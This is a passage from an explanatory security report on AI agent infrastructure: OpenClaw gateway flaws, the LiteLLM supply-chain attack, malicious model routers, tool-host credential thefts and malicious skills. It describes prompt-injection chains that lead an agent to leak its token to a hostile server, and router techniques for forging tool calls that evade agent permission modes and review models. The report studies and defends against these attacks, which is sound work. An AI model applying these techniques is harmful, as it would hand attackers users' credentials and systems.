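The best evidence for the default setting in the versions most people were running is OpenClaw's document of 25 January, written days before the patch. It gives loopback as the default and says that only local clients can connect. This means that an ordinary installation was not exposed until somebody changed the setting or put a proxy in front of it. Censys also describes OpenClaw as listening locally by default. Constantinescu and ClawDocs, however, blame the default for the exposure, saying that the gateway listened on 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has, including public ones. Techzine attributes the same claim to SecurityScorecard.

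Many people wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, and Cruz found that the most common approach was to rent a cloud server and open the gateway to the internet. Owners could choose during setup to have the gateway listen on all connections. Those who did then saw an error about an insecure connection, which also named the setting that would switch off the check on which device was connecting.

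Containers, which package a program with its own internal network, are an exception. In one version of OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway still defaulted to loopback in containers, which made it unreachable from outside them. The documentation suggested listening on all connections as one workaround. According to OpenClaw's current overview, *Security*, container images now listen on all connections by default. The gateway does not start in this mode without a login, and whether a stranger can reach it depends on how the owner connects the container to the network.

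### The 470 advisories

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) analysed the 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. That is an average of more than six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, while developers were still fixing the first group, and 247 more came in March and April. The gateway's connection interface had the most advisories, at 121. Seven of these were critical and 47 were high in severity. The code for chat channels had 119, and skills and plugins had 28.

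Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of these flaws to each part of the program deciding separately whom to trust. OpenClaw had separate code for 15 chat platforms, and each piece checked in its own way whether a sender was on the owner's list of permitted people. In 13 advisories, the code identified senders by a name that users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass as Alice. On Telegram, someone could claim a username that a permitted person had given up and gain that person's permission. Both platforms give every account a permanent identifier, which the code could have used instead.

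The developers had even written an automatic test to confirm that permitted Telegram usernames worked, which was changed after the fix to confirm that they don't. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. But centralising this decision inside the program has the usual drawback that a mistake in the shared check could let strangers in through all 15 channels.

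Modest flaws in OpenClaw could also combine because its parts handled trust separately, each relying on another part or the owner to have checked its input. One part would send its token to any gateway address it received, and another let the agent supply such an address when it used a tool. A third let anyone with the token rewrite the rules for approving commands. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent connect to a hostile server, collect the token there, and then approve any command. The result resembles CVE-2026-25253 but doesn't require the owner to open a link.

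OpenClaw's sudden fame attracted an unusual number of researchers, so the total of 470 does not show that it was worse than similar programs. The total is also not a count of attacks. The explanation is more convincing than the total, because the same mistake with changeable names appeared in the code for several chat platforms.

### Several people on one gateway

Suppose Ana runs a gateway with her mailbox connected and lets her colleague Ben message the agent. According to OpenClaw's January document, all direct messages went into one session by default so that the agent would remember a conversation across devices. Ben could then ask the agent about something Ana had discussed with it. When several people can message the agent, OpenClaw recommends a setting that gives each sender a separate session.

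Users in separate sessions still share the same accounts. If Ben asks the agent to send an email, the email goes out from Ana's mailbox under her name. He can also ask for her files. The same OpenClaw document describes a friendly tester who asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder, and the agent posted the list in a group chat.

Sharing the gateway's login token gives away much more. According to *Network exposure*, anyone with this token has effectively full access to the gateway's web interfaces, even if they request narrower powers. If Ben had Ana's token, the gateway would treat him as the owner, and he could change the tool policies, approve commands and pair new devices. OpenClaw's guide to trusted proxies describes a newer option, in which a proxy logs each person in and identifies them to the gateway. The gateway can then give Ben fewer powers than Ana.

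In its March security document, OpenClaw assumes "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", and it has never presented the gateway as a barrier between people who distrust each other. It currently advises running a separate gateway for each group of people who trust one another. Its recommended secure settings keep people's messages separate and deny the agent access to the shell and most file tools. Those settings would stop Ben from reading Ana's files through the agent, but Ana would lose much of what makes the agent useful.

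### Which cases are centralisation

Ana's gateway is a small case of centralisation, because one break-in exposes all the accounts that people have connected to it. Companies that host agents are larger cases, because a single weakness could expose many customers. Eykholt and colleagues tested two commercial agent products in 2025. One fixed bugs in customers' code. By hiding instructions in a bug report, the testers obtained a shell on the company's servers, from which they could reach storage containing copies of subscribed customers' projects. The other product let users build their own agents, but files stayed on its servers between sessions, so one user might find what another had left behind.

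CVE-2026-25253 and the reverse-proxy fault are shared flaws. An attacker had to lure each owner to a malicious page or find each badly configured proxy, but the same page could work on every victim, and anyone can scan the internet for gateways. Most of the 470 advisories also describe shared flaws, at least for owners who used the affected feature. A port that an owner chose to open is neither a shared flaw nor centralisation, although thousands of owners made the same choice for the same reason.

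Claw Times notes that OpenClaw had no central way to update installations or switch them off, so each administrator had to install the patch separately. Techzine reported that most of the gateways in SecurityScorecard's data were still running versions older than 2026.1.29.

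## Gateways that carry traffic to the model: LiteLLM and third-party routers

A model gateway can serve every agent in a company, and a router can serve thousands of agents belonging to unrelated users. LiteLLM is the leading open-source model gateway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that its packaged version has been downloaded over 240 million times from Docker Hub. They also describe OpenRouter, a large commercial router that offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

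### Why the gateway sees plain text

As in the earlier mail example, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the model gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. The whole exchange is therefore in plain text inside the gateway, including tool results and any credentials in them (Xie, Wu and colleagues, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026).

The agent can check that it has reached the right gateway, but not that a reply is the one the provider sent. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would reveal changes to a reply in transit. A request may also pass through several routers, each of which can read and alter the traffic. The customer usually configures only the first and can't see the others, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

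Someone who controls a gateway can read its traffic, which for a coding agent includes source code and any password in a file the agent opens. They can also take the keys used to access model providers. If a company runs its own gateway, these are the company's keys, and a thief can keep using them after the company has cleaned the machine. A router's provider keys normally belong to its operator, so its customers lose less if those keys are stolen.

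They can also alter replies, which is usually the most dangerous of the three. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the model replies with a tool call that runs the test. The gateway could replace that call with one that downloads and runs an attacker's program, or keep the call and add a second one. The agent receives a reply in the format it expects and carries it out with the developer's permissions.

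A forged tool call does not come from the model, which may have received an unaltered request and answered it properly. The attack therefore differs from prompt injection, and training models to resist hidden instructions does nothing to stop it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that developers use to check software for known vulnerabilities. SOCRadar, which sells monitoring for leaked data, gives the fullest timeline in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated build system and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones.

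On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a label for a particular version of some code, and its owner can move it to a different version. Projects that requested Trivy by a tag they already trusted received the malicious code.

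LiteLLM's build system also installed Trivy, without pinning it to one exact, reviewed version. The malicious scanner exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, and thirteen minutes later 1.82.8. PyPI quarantined both about 40 minutes after the first appeared.

The code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway's own program and ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran the code every time Python started on a machine with the package, even if nobody there used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that people could have received the package without choosing it, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically.

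The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. It also collected keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. On Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the group. SOCRadar says the attack was discovered because a bug in the code started so many processes that machines ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes traced them to LiteLLM.

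The attack did not affect LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run. The image pinned its dependencies to specific versions, so it did not fetch the new releases. If LiteLLM had also pinned the scanner in its build system, the attackers would probably have needed another way in.

Accounts differ on how the releases reached PyPI. CloudSEK, a security company that studied the stolen data, initially said the poisoned build published them. LiteLLM found signs that the attackers had bypassed its build system and uploaded them directly. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts described stages of one attack, since its own evidence concerned how the attackers got the credential. An advisory from the Python Packaging Authority supports this sequence. Help Net Security instead blames dependency confusion,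 in which an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one, but LiteLLM's report does not mention it.

The attackers could have stolen credentials the same way through any popular package, because the theft did not depend on LiteLLM's position between agents and models. LiteLLM was a valuable target because a machine that runs it often holds keys for several providers. Code inside the gateway could also have read prompts or forged replies, but LiteLLM's report describes only the theft of credentials.

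### How many organisations were affected

Published figures range from more than 2,100 organisations to more than 2,500. They appear to come from one collection of about 434,000 files that the attackers captured. CloudSEK says it obtained the collection from confidential sources. It matched the files to organisations by details like the names of build machines and the email domains of developers. A match indicates whose systems a file came from, but not whether anyone used the credentials in it.

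The lower figure comes from the list CloudSEK published, and the list's totals appear in the title of Kurmi (2026), *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*. SOCRadar analysed a nearly identical set of 2,188 records. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports a separate count by the security company Hudson Rock. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) gives a lower figure for the group's attacks as a whole.

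| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK, in The Hacker News | Organisations potentially exposed | Over 2,500 |
| Hudson Rock, in eSecurity Planet | Business domains tied to data from build machines | 2,488 |
| SOCRadar | Records with an identifiable organisation | 2,188 |
| Kurmi | Organisations on CloudSEK's list | 2,186 |
| Otto | Organisations compromised by TeamPCP's attacks | Over 1,000 |

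Hudson Rock found 118,829 dumps from build machines among the 434,000 files, and one organisation could account for thousands. Some reports describe the files as 434,000 build pipelines, but CloudSEK does not claim this.

Most of the organisations in these counts were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 records, or 95%, showed activity before 24 March, the day of the releases. The earliest activity was on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. Some of these 2,085 organisations may also have installed LiteLLM, but the attackers already had data from their systems. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March or later.

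SOCRadar also estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of automated installations during the 40 minutes, based on 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM a day. At an even rate, that daily figure gives only about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, including pinned older versions that were safe.

By the best estimate, the attackers captured data from about 2,200 identifiable organisations during those five days, mostly through Trivy. SOCRadar rates about 1,200 of the matches (56%) as high confidence. The number harmed by LiteLLM itself is unknown, partly because the files come from build systems and probably miss many laptops and servers. The AI recruiting company Mercor has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes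 of compressed data.

### The arrests and the credentials still in circulation

TeamPCP had used this method on many projects. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of the cycle, in which the group puts malware in a tool that programmers use, steals those programmers' publishing credentials, and uses them to put malware in more tools. The group reached LiteLLM through Trivy in this way, and could have used a publishing credential stolen through LiteLLM to reach another project.

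On 26 August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. The authorities allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

The arrests did not make the stolen credentials useless, because a copied key normally works until it expires or its owner cancels it. In July, the FBI had warned that criminals were likely to use the credentials long after the theft. TechRadar reported in August that some of them still worked nearly five months after it. SOCRadar saw a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data. It also cites a finding by the security company Sophos that at least one ransomware attack had used credentials from TeamPCP.

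LiteLLM responded to the March attack with a new build system with isolated environments and stronger checks. But in October, attackers again published malicious LiteLLM packages, this time on both PyPI and Docker. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) traces the October attack to stolen login tokens for GitHub's command-line tool, which the attackers used to push the packages and to approve them. Requiring approval offers little protection if an attacker can use stolen tokens to grant it.

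### Flaws in LiteLLM's own code

Attackers can also break into a gateway through flaws in its code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has reported that attacks on one LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, began about 36 hours after its disclosure, and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed a chain of LiteLLM flaws as exploited. SOCRadar describes a chain of two flaws, CVE-2026-48710 and CVE-2026-42271, that researchers reported in June. An attacker could use this chain to skip the login and run commands on the gateway by manipulating the part of a web request that names its destination.

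As with OpenClaw's patch, updating LiteLLM does not cancel stolen keys, so a patched gateway will still accept an administrator key that an attacker has copied.

### Routers that stole and altered traffic

LiteLLM's developers were honest and outsiders compromised their software, but a router's own operator may be dishonest. *Your Agent Is Mine* is the main attempt to measure how often this happens. Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's summary in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back and watched the result. They also exposed decoy credentials to the routers and monitored whether anyone used them.

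| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |

About 2% of all the routers altered tool calls, and about 4% of the free ones used the cloud credential. One router also emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

The true rates among the sampled routers are probably higher. Of the nine routers that altered tool calls, one waited for 50 requests before it acted, and another targeted only agents running without human approval on Rust or Go projects. A short test on a project in another language would have missed both, and the researchers may have missed others like them. They could detect a stolen credential only if someone used it, and they could not see whether operators read or stored prompts. However, the sample came from cheap and free services,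 so the rates are a poor guide to large commercial routers or gateways that companies run themselves.

An honest router can also pass traffic to a dishonest one or use a stolen key. To study this, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and some of that traffic contained more credentials.

The researchers also set up weakly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and strangers soon began routing traffic through them. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without needing approval for each step. Anyone operating such a relay could have sent commands to those agents, whose owners probably didn't know the relay existed.

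### Forged tool calls in four coding agents

*Your Agent Is Mine* measured what routers did, and Fu and colleagues tested whether agents would stop them. Their test used 400 forged tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and carrying out supply-chain attacks. Of these, 277 ran shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing files.

The researchers recorded the provider's replies while agents worked normally on three real bug-fixing tasks. They then replayed the recordings to the agents through their own router and altered one reply in each run, so ordinary variation in the model's answers could not explain any difference. Each test tried 400 forged calls on all three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs.

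They altered the replies in four ways:

- The router replaced the reply with the forged call.
- It kept the reply and added the forged call.
- It inserted the call and had a model rewrite the explanation to match.
- It generated a new reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using two sets of probabilities from the same model. One set came from the developer's request alone and the other from a version that included the attacker's instructions. The router chose each token from the mixture 0.75 × *p*(with the attacker's instructions) + 0.25 × *p*(without them). This left no visible join between the honest and forged text.

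The four agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, blocked none of the forged calls with any of the four methods or in any of the ten permission settings that the researchers tried. One setting was Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only. The restriction is an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on tool calls that the model hadn't made. Some settings included an automatic review, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

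The agents could not check where a tool call came from, so this result is less surprising than it looks. The researchers tested agents working without a person's approval and left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions as they arise. A careful developer might have refused some of the commands, though perhaps not when the explanation had been rewritten to match.

Developers would also have had trouble noticing the attack afterwards, because the agent usually finished about as much work as before despite having carried out the attacker's command. When the researchers tested Claude Code with four models, the share of tasks it completed fell by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points after an attack.

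Two added defences helped. One allowed a command only if its web domains and packages were on an approved list. The other had a separate model review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router. The ranges below cover the four attack methods.

| Defence in Claude Code | Forged calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that were legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved domains and packages | 31–44% | 30–44% |
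| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

A list of domains and packages can't catch a forged call that adds a bug to the developer's own code. Edits to existing files, which made up 12% of the forged calls, never triggered a check by the reviewing models. Even a defence that stops half of all attempts gives limited protection against a router that can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, at least one of four will succeed about 94% of the time, although the blocked ones might alert the developer.

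The experiment used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and forged call once per setting, so the percentages could be quite different for other work. The agents' built-in protections failed completely, and they would probably fail in other tasks too, because the agents trust whatever the router delivers.

### Running the router in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system meant to prevent the router's operator from reading or changing the traffic. It uses an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the program inside the enclave. A customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program they trust.

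With AEGIS, the agent sends its request to a small program on the customer's own machine. The program checks the attestation and sends the request, encrypted, to the enclave only if the check passes. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still checks customers' keys, chooses which provider account to use and counts tokens for billing, but it never has access to the text. In the researchers' tests, forged tool calls and searches for secrets succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

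The attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is honest. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles plain text to 851 lines so that customers could review it. They planted ten faults in test copies and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging for a first check, but a dishonest operator could hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did.

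AEGIS also leaves the providers' keys outside the enclave, in the operator's ordinary software. An attacker who broke into that software could not get the customers' prompts but could still steal the keys, as the LiteLLM attackers did. The researchers suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can use them, but their prototype does not do this. A poisoned update to the enclave's program would change its fingerprint, so customers who check each version themselves could refuse it. Customers who accept any version with the operator's signature would have less protection if someone stole the signing key.

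The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a reply, which earlier research has shown can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest and that the hardware works as intended, although researchers have broken other enclaves. It does not stop prompt injection, because the model itself makes the harmful call and the enclave delivers it unchanged.

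AEGIS added little delay to model calls, which took about a second. The median delay for a short request was 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 would have occurred with the same relay outside an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request.

Customers also lose some useful functions. The enclave must pass everything on unchanged, so it can't log prompts, remove sensitive details or translate between providers' formats. A company that installed a gateway to keep central logs would have to record the text somewhere else. Somebody also has to review the enclave's program whenever it changes. A company might accept these drawbacks for a router it depends on, but people who choose free routers to save money seem less likely to.

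Fu and colleagues want providers to guarantee the integrity of their replies. If a provider signed each reply, an agent could reject any that a router had changed, whatever hardware the router used. But every provider would have to support signing, and the router could still read the traffic.

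## Services that host tools and keep credentials for many customers

A model gateway such as LiteLLM stores keys to model providers, while a tool host may store credentials for its customers' mailboxes, code and sales records. Customers provide these credentials so that the host can act for them, an arrangement called delegated access. Each customer decides separately to do this, but the host ends up holding credentials for all of them.

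### How a customer delegates access

The simplest way to give a tool host access to another service is to paste in an API key from that service. An API key is a password for programs, and it usually works until its owner cancels it. The main alternative is OAuth, the standard behind the pages where users approve an app's access to their accounts. If a user connects a tool host to Gmail this way, Google shows the permissions the host is requesting. Once the user agrees, Google gives the host an access token, which typically expires after about an hour. Google often also issues a refresh token, which the host can exchange for new access tokens for months. The host never receives the user's password, and the user can cancel the host's access in their Google account.

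Arcade, a company in this market, explains that agent services keep refresh tokens on their own servers because agents also work while their users are away. The services also often request broad permissions because they can't predict which tools a user will need.

Composio, a tool host for developers who build agents, says it stores these tokens encrypted (O'Leary, *Two questions every security review asks us*, September 2026). When an agent asks to send an email, Composio works out which user the request is for, decrypts that user's token and attaches it to the request to the mail provider. The agent and its model never see the token, so a prompt injection can't make them reveal it, although it can still make the agent misuse the mailbox. But because the host must be able to decrypt any user's token whenever an agent needs it, an attacker who controls the part of the system that does the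 decryption may be able to read the tokens.

### The Smithery flaw

Smithery is a registry and host for MCP servers. Developers submit a server's code, and Smithery builds and runs it. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, discovered that a single malicious submission could give an attacker control of almost everything Smithery hosted.

Each submission included a settings file that told Smithery's build machine which folder to copy into the new server. Smithery did not check that the folder was part of the submission, so the researchers were able to choose one outside it, which turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the builds. The build machine copied the contents and, following the researchers' build instructions, sent them out over the internet. One of the files held a key for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines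 ran Smithery's servers.

The build machine used this key to store finished servers with Fly.io. Fly.io has only one type of key, which can also control running machines if the account behind it has permission, and Smithery's did. Anyone with the key could run commands on all 3,243 applications in the account. Most were MCP servers, and some were part of Smithery's own infrastructure.

The researchers then recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found a customer's key for the Brave search service in a request. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys as customers used their tools. GitGuardian estimates that this could have exposed thousands of customers, but it did not count them. An attacker could also have inserted prompt injections into the tools' results, exposing every agent that relied on those tools.

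GitGuardian found the build fault on 10 June and reported the full attack to Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replaced the key the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) reports the same. However, GitGuardian does not describe a search of Smithery's logs or say how long the flaw had existed, so an earlier theft remains possible.

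The attack needed three separate mistakes by Smithery:

- It accepted a folder from outside the submission.
- It left a key where a stranger's build could read it.
- It gave that key control over every running server.

The first two mistakes exposed the files on a build machine, and the third extended the damage to all customers. Limiting the key to storing finished servers would have stopped the attack that GitGuardian demonstrated. But if the limited key could still overwrite other developers' stored servers, an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and waited for Smithery to run them. A key that worked only for the server being built would have prevented this too.

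### The Salesloft Drift theft

Two months later, attackers stole and used credentials that Drift held for many companies. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

The attackers started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stored code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The attackers had access to the account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account or Drift's systems, so the mistakes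 can't be counted as they can for Smithery.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might let them into other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

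Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Some later reports drop the word "potentially", including one in SecurityWeek that describes more than 700 as compromised.

The internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare (2025) was one of the affected companies and published a timeline of the attack. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August learning how its support records were organised. On 17 August, they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. The break-in at Salesloft therefore put its customers'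 own customers at risk, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

Leaving Salesloft did not necessarily end a customer's exposure. Trend Micro reports that the attackers also breached SpyCloud, a former customer, which suggests that nobody had cancelled its token when the contract ended.

Attackers have since repeated the method. In late October 2025, they stole Salesforce tokens from another connected application, Gainsight, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes a similar theft in June 2026 from Klue, which also connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service, and the code collected access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed the next day, and Klue cut off the access that morning.

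### Breaches of agent services in 2026

The best-documented breach of a hosted agent service happened at Composio on 21 May 2026. According to a bulletin that the company updated for several days (Composio, 2026), the attacker first gained control of an internal agent that monitored Composio's systems and reported faults in its connectors. The attacker used this agent to get into the automated systems that repaired those faults, then registered malicious tools and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio carried out customers' requests.

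Composio listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and a handful for other services, including some of its own test accounts. It put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies roughly 1.4 to 2 million active connections overall. The attacker probably also had access to 5,241 API keys that customers used to connect to Composio itself. Some of those keys may have been enough to obtain more tokens, because Composio's system could return users' access tokens to a customer who had turned off masking. Composio stopped returning the tokens after the breach, and O'Leary says it now stores only hashes of its own keys, from which nobody can recover the originals.

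Many of the people affected had no direct relationship with Composio; they had connected their accounts to products that used it, such as Hyperagent. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says the company, also a Composio customer, first understood that it was unaffected, then received advice to replace all its keys and reset every connected account.

A breach at Context.ai, a smaller service, shows how much access one user can grant. Context.ai offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other accounts. Trend Micro traces the breach to an infostealer (malware that steals passwords and keys) that infected the company in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems and shut them down, but it learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), one token belonged to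 an employee of the web hosting company Vercel, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter Vercel's systems. The attacker then decrypted settings, which can include database passwords and API keys, that some customers had stored with their websites. Customers could mark a setting as sensitive so that no one could read it back, and the attacker obtained only unmarked settings. Vercel had never been a customer of Context.ai.

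The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports the newest case, in which an intruder entered a system at OpenCode, the maker of a coding agent, on 16 October. OpenCode's hosted Console lets team members use a shared model-provider key without seeing it. The company told the affected 1.4% of Console users to cancel their keys. It has not confirmed that anyone copied or used the keys, but several users reported charges they did not recognise, including one who put the loss at $1,700. A spending limit in Console could not have prevented such charges, because someone with a copied key can use it directly with the provider.

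### Permanent keys and short-lived tokens

Short-lived tokens would have helped Smithery's customers most after Smithery replaced its Fly.io key. If an attacker had been recording traffic before 14 June, the replacement would have ended the recording, but any permanent keys already copied would still have worked, whereas copied access tokens would have expired within hours. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers use permanent keys, although the protocol's guidance recommends OAuth.

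Making the Fly.io key expire quickly would have done little to protect it. The researchers' instructions ran during a build, when the key had to be valid, so even a ten-minute key would have given an automated attack time to start. Narrower permissions would have helped far more.

Klue is a better example of what expiry can prevent. The attacker used a GitHub token that had been compromised earlier, and investigators could not find out how. If the token had expired before 11 June, the attacker could not have started with it. Klue has since banned such tokens and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

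The credentials stolen from Drift were already OAuth tokens. When a service stores refresh tokens with access tokens, a thief who takes both can keep obtaining new access tokens, so the short life of each one offers little protection. Without refresh tokens, the attackers would have had to return to Drift's systems for fresh access. But the final export from Cloudflare took about three minutes, so an access token that lasted an hour would have been enough for it. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected services every week. The attackers had access for about four and a half days between their first login and the export, so a fixed weekly replacement would have had about a 65% chance of interrupting them. Attackers who expected this could have exported the data sooner.

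Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do while a stolen token still works. Vercel's employee could have given the office suite access to only a few documents, which probably would not have let the attacker take over the account. If Cloudflare's Drift token had been able to create support cases but not read old ones, the text stolen from those cases would have been protected. However, an agent still needs enough permissions to do its job. A mail assistant has to read mail, so a thief with its token could read the same messages.

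OAuth also makes it easier to cancel access for many people at once. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel Drift's tokens without waiting for each customer, and Composio did the same for connections to about 100 services. But Composio could not cancel most of the API keys that users had pasted in. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) told users to cancel each of these keys at the service that issued it and create a new one. Disconnecting an account in Hyperagent deleted only Hyperagent's copy of the credential and left the original working.

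Another protection is to make a token useless to anyone but the service that received it. Okta, which sells login software, was a Drift customer, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that a standard called DPoP could have prevented the wider theft. With DPoP, a service must prove with each request that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so a stolen token alone is useless. Neither method would reliably stop an attacker who runs code inside the service, as happened at Composio, because the attacker could send requests from an approved address and use the service's own software to supply the proof.

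## What counts as a malicious skill, and how many there are

The attackers who broke into Drift and Composio took credentials that customers had already handed over. On a marketplace, an attacker has to get people to install something, usually by publishing a skill that looks useful. Estimates of the share of malicious skills range from less than 0.1% to about 17%, partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

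### Intent and effect

A skill is malicious if someone designed it to make an agent do things that its user has not agreed to and that harm the user or other people. Suppose two weather skills send their users' API keys to an outside server, one because its publisher wrote it to steal keys and the other because its publisher forgot to remove some debugging code. Users lose control of their keys either way, but only the first skill is malicious. The second is vulnerable, meaning it has a flaw an attacker could exploit.

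*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses a similar definition. It requires at least one of six kinds of behaviour, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, together with signs that the abuse was intentional. Researchers have to infer intent, often from concealment. For example, a skill that uploads data is more suspicious if its description doesn't mention the upload.

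Vulnerable skills are much more common than malicious ones. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. They counted deliberate attacks, careless code and risky habits as vulnerabilities because their tool could not reliably tell them apart. Even among the 5.2% of skills with the most serious patterns, some may be honest mistakes. The 26.1% therefore estimates how many skills deserve closer review.

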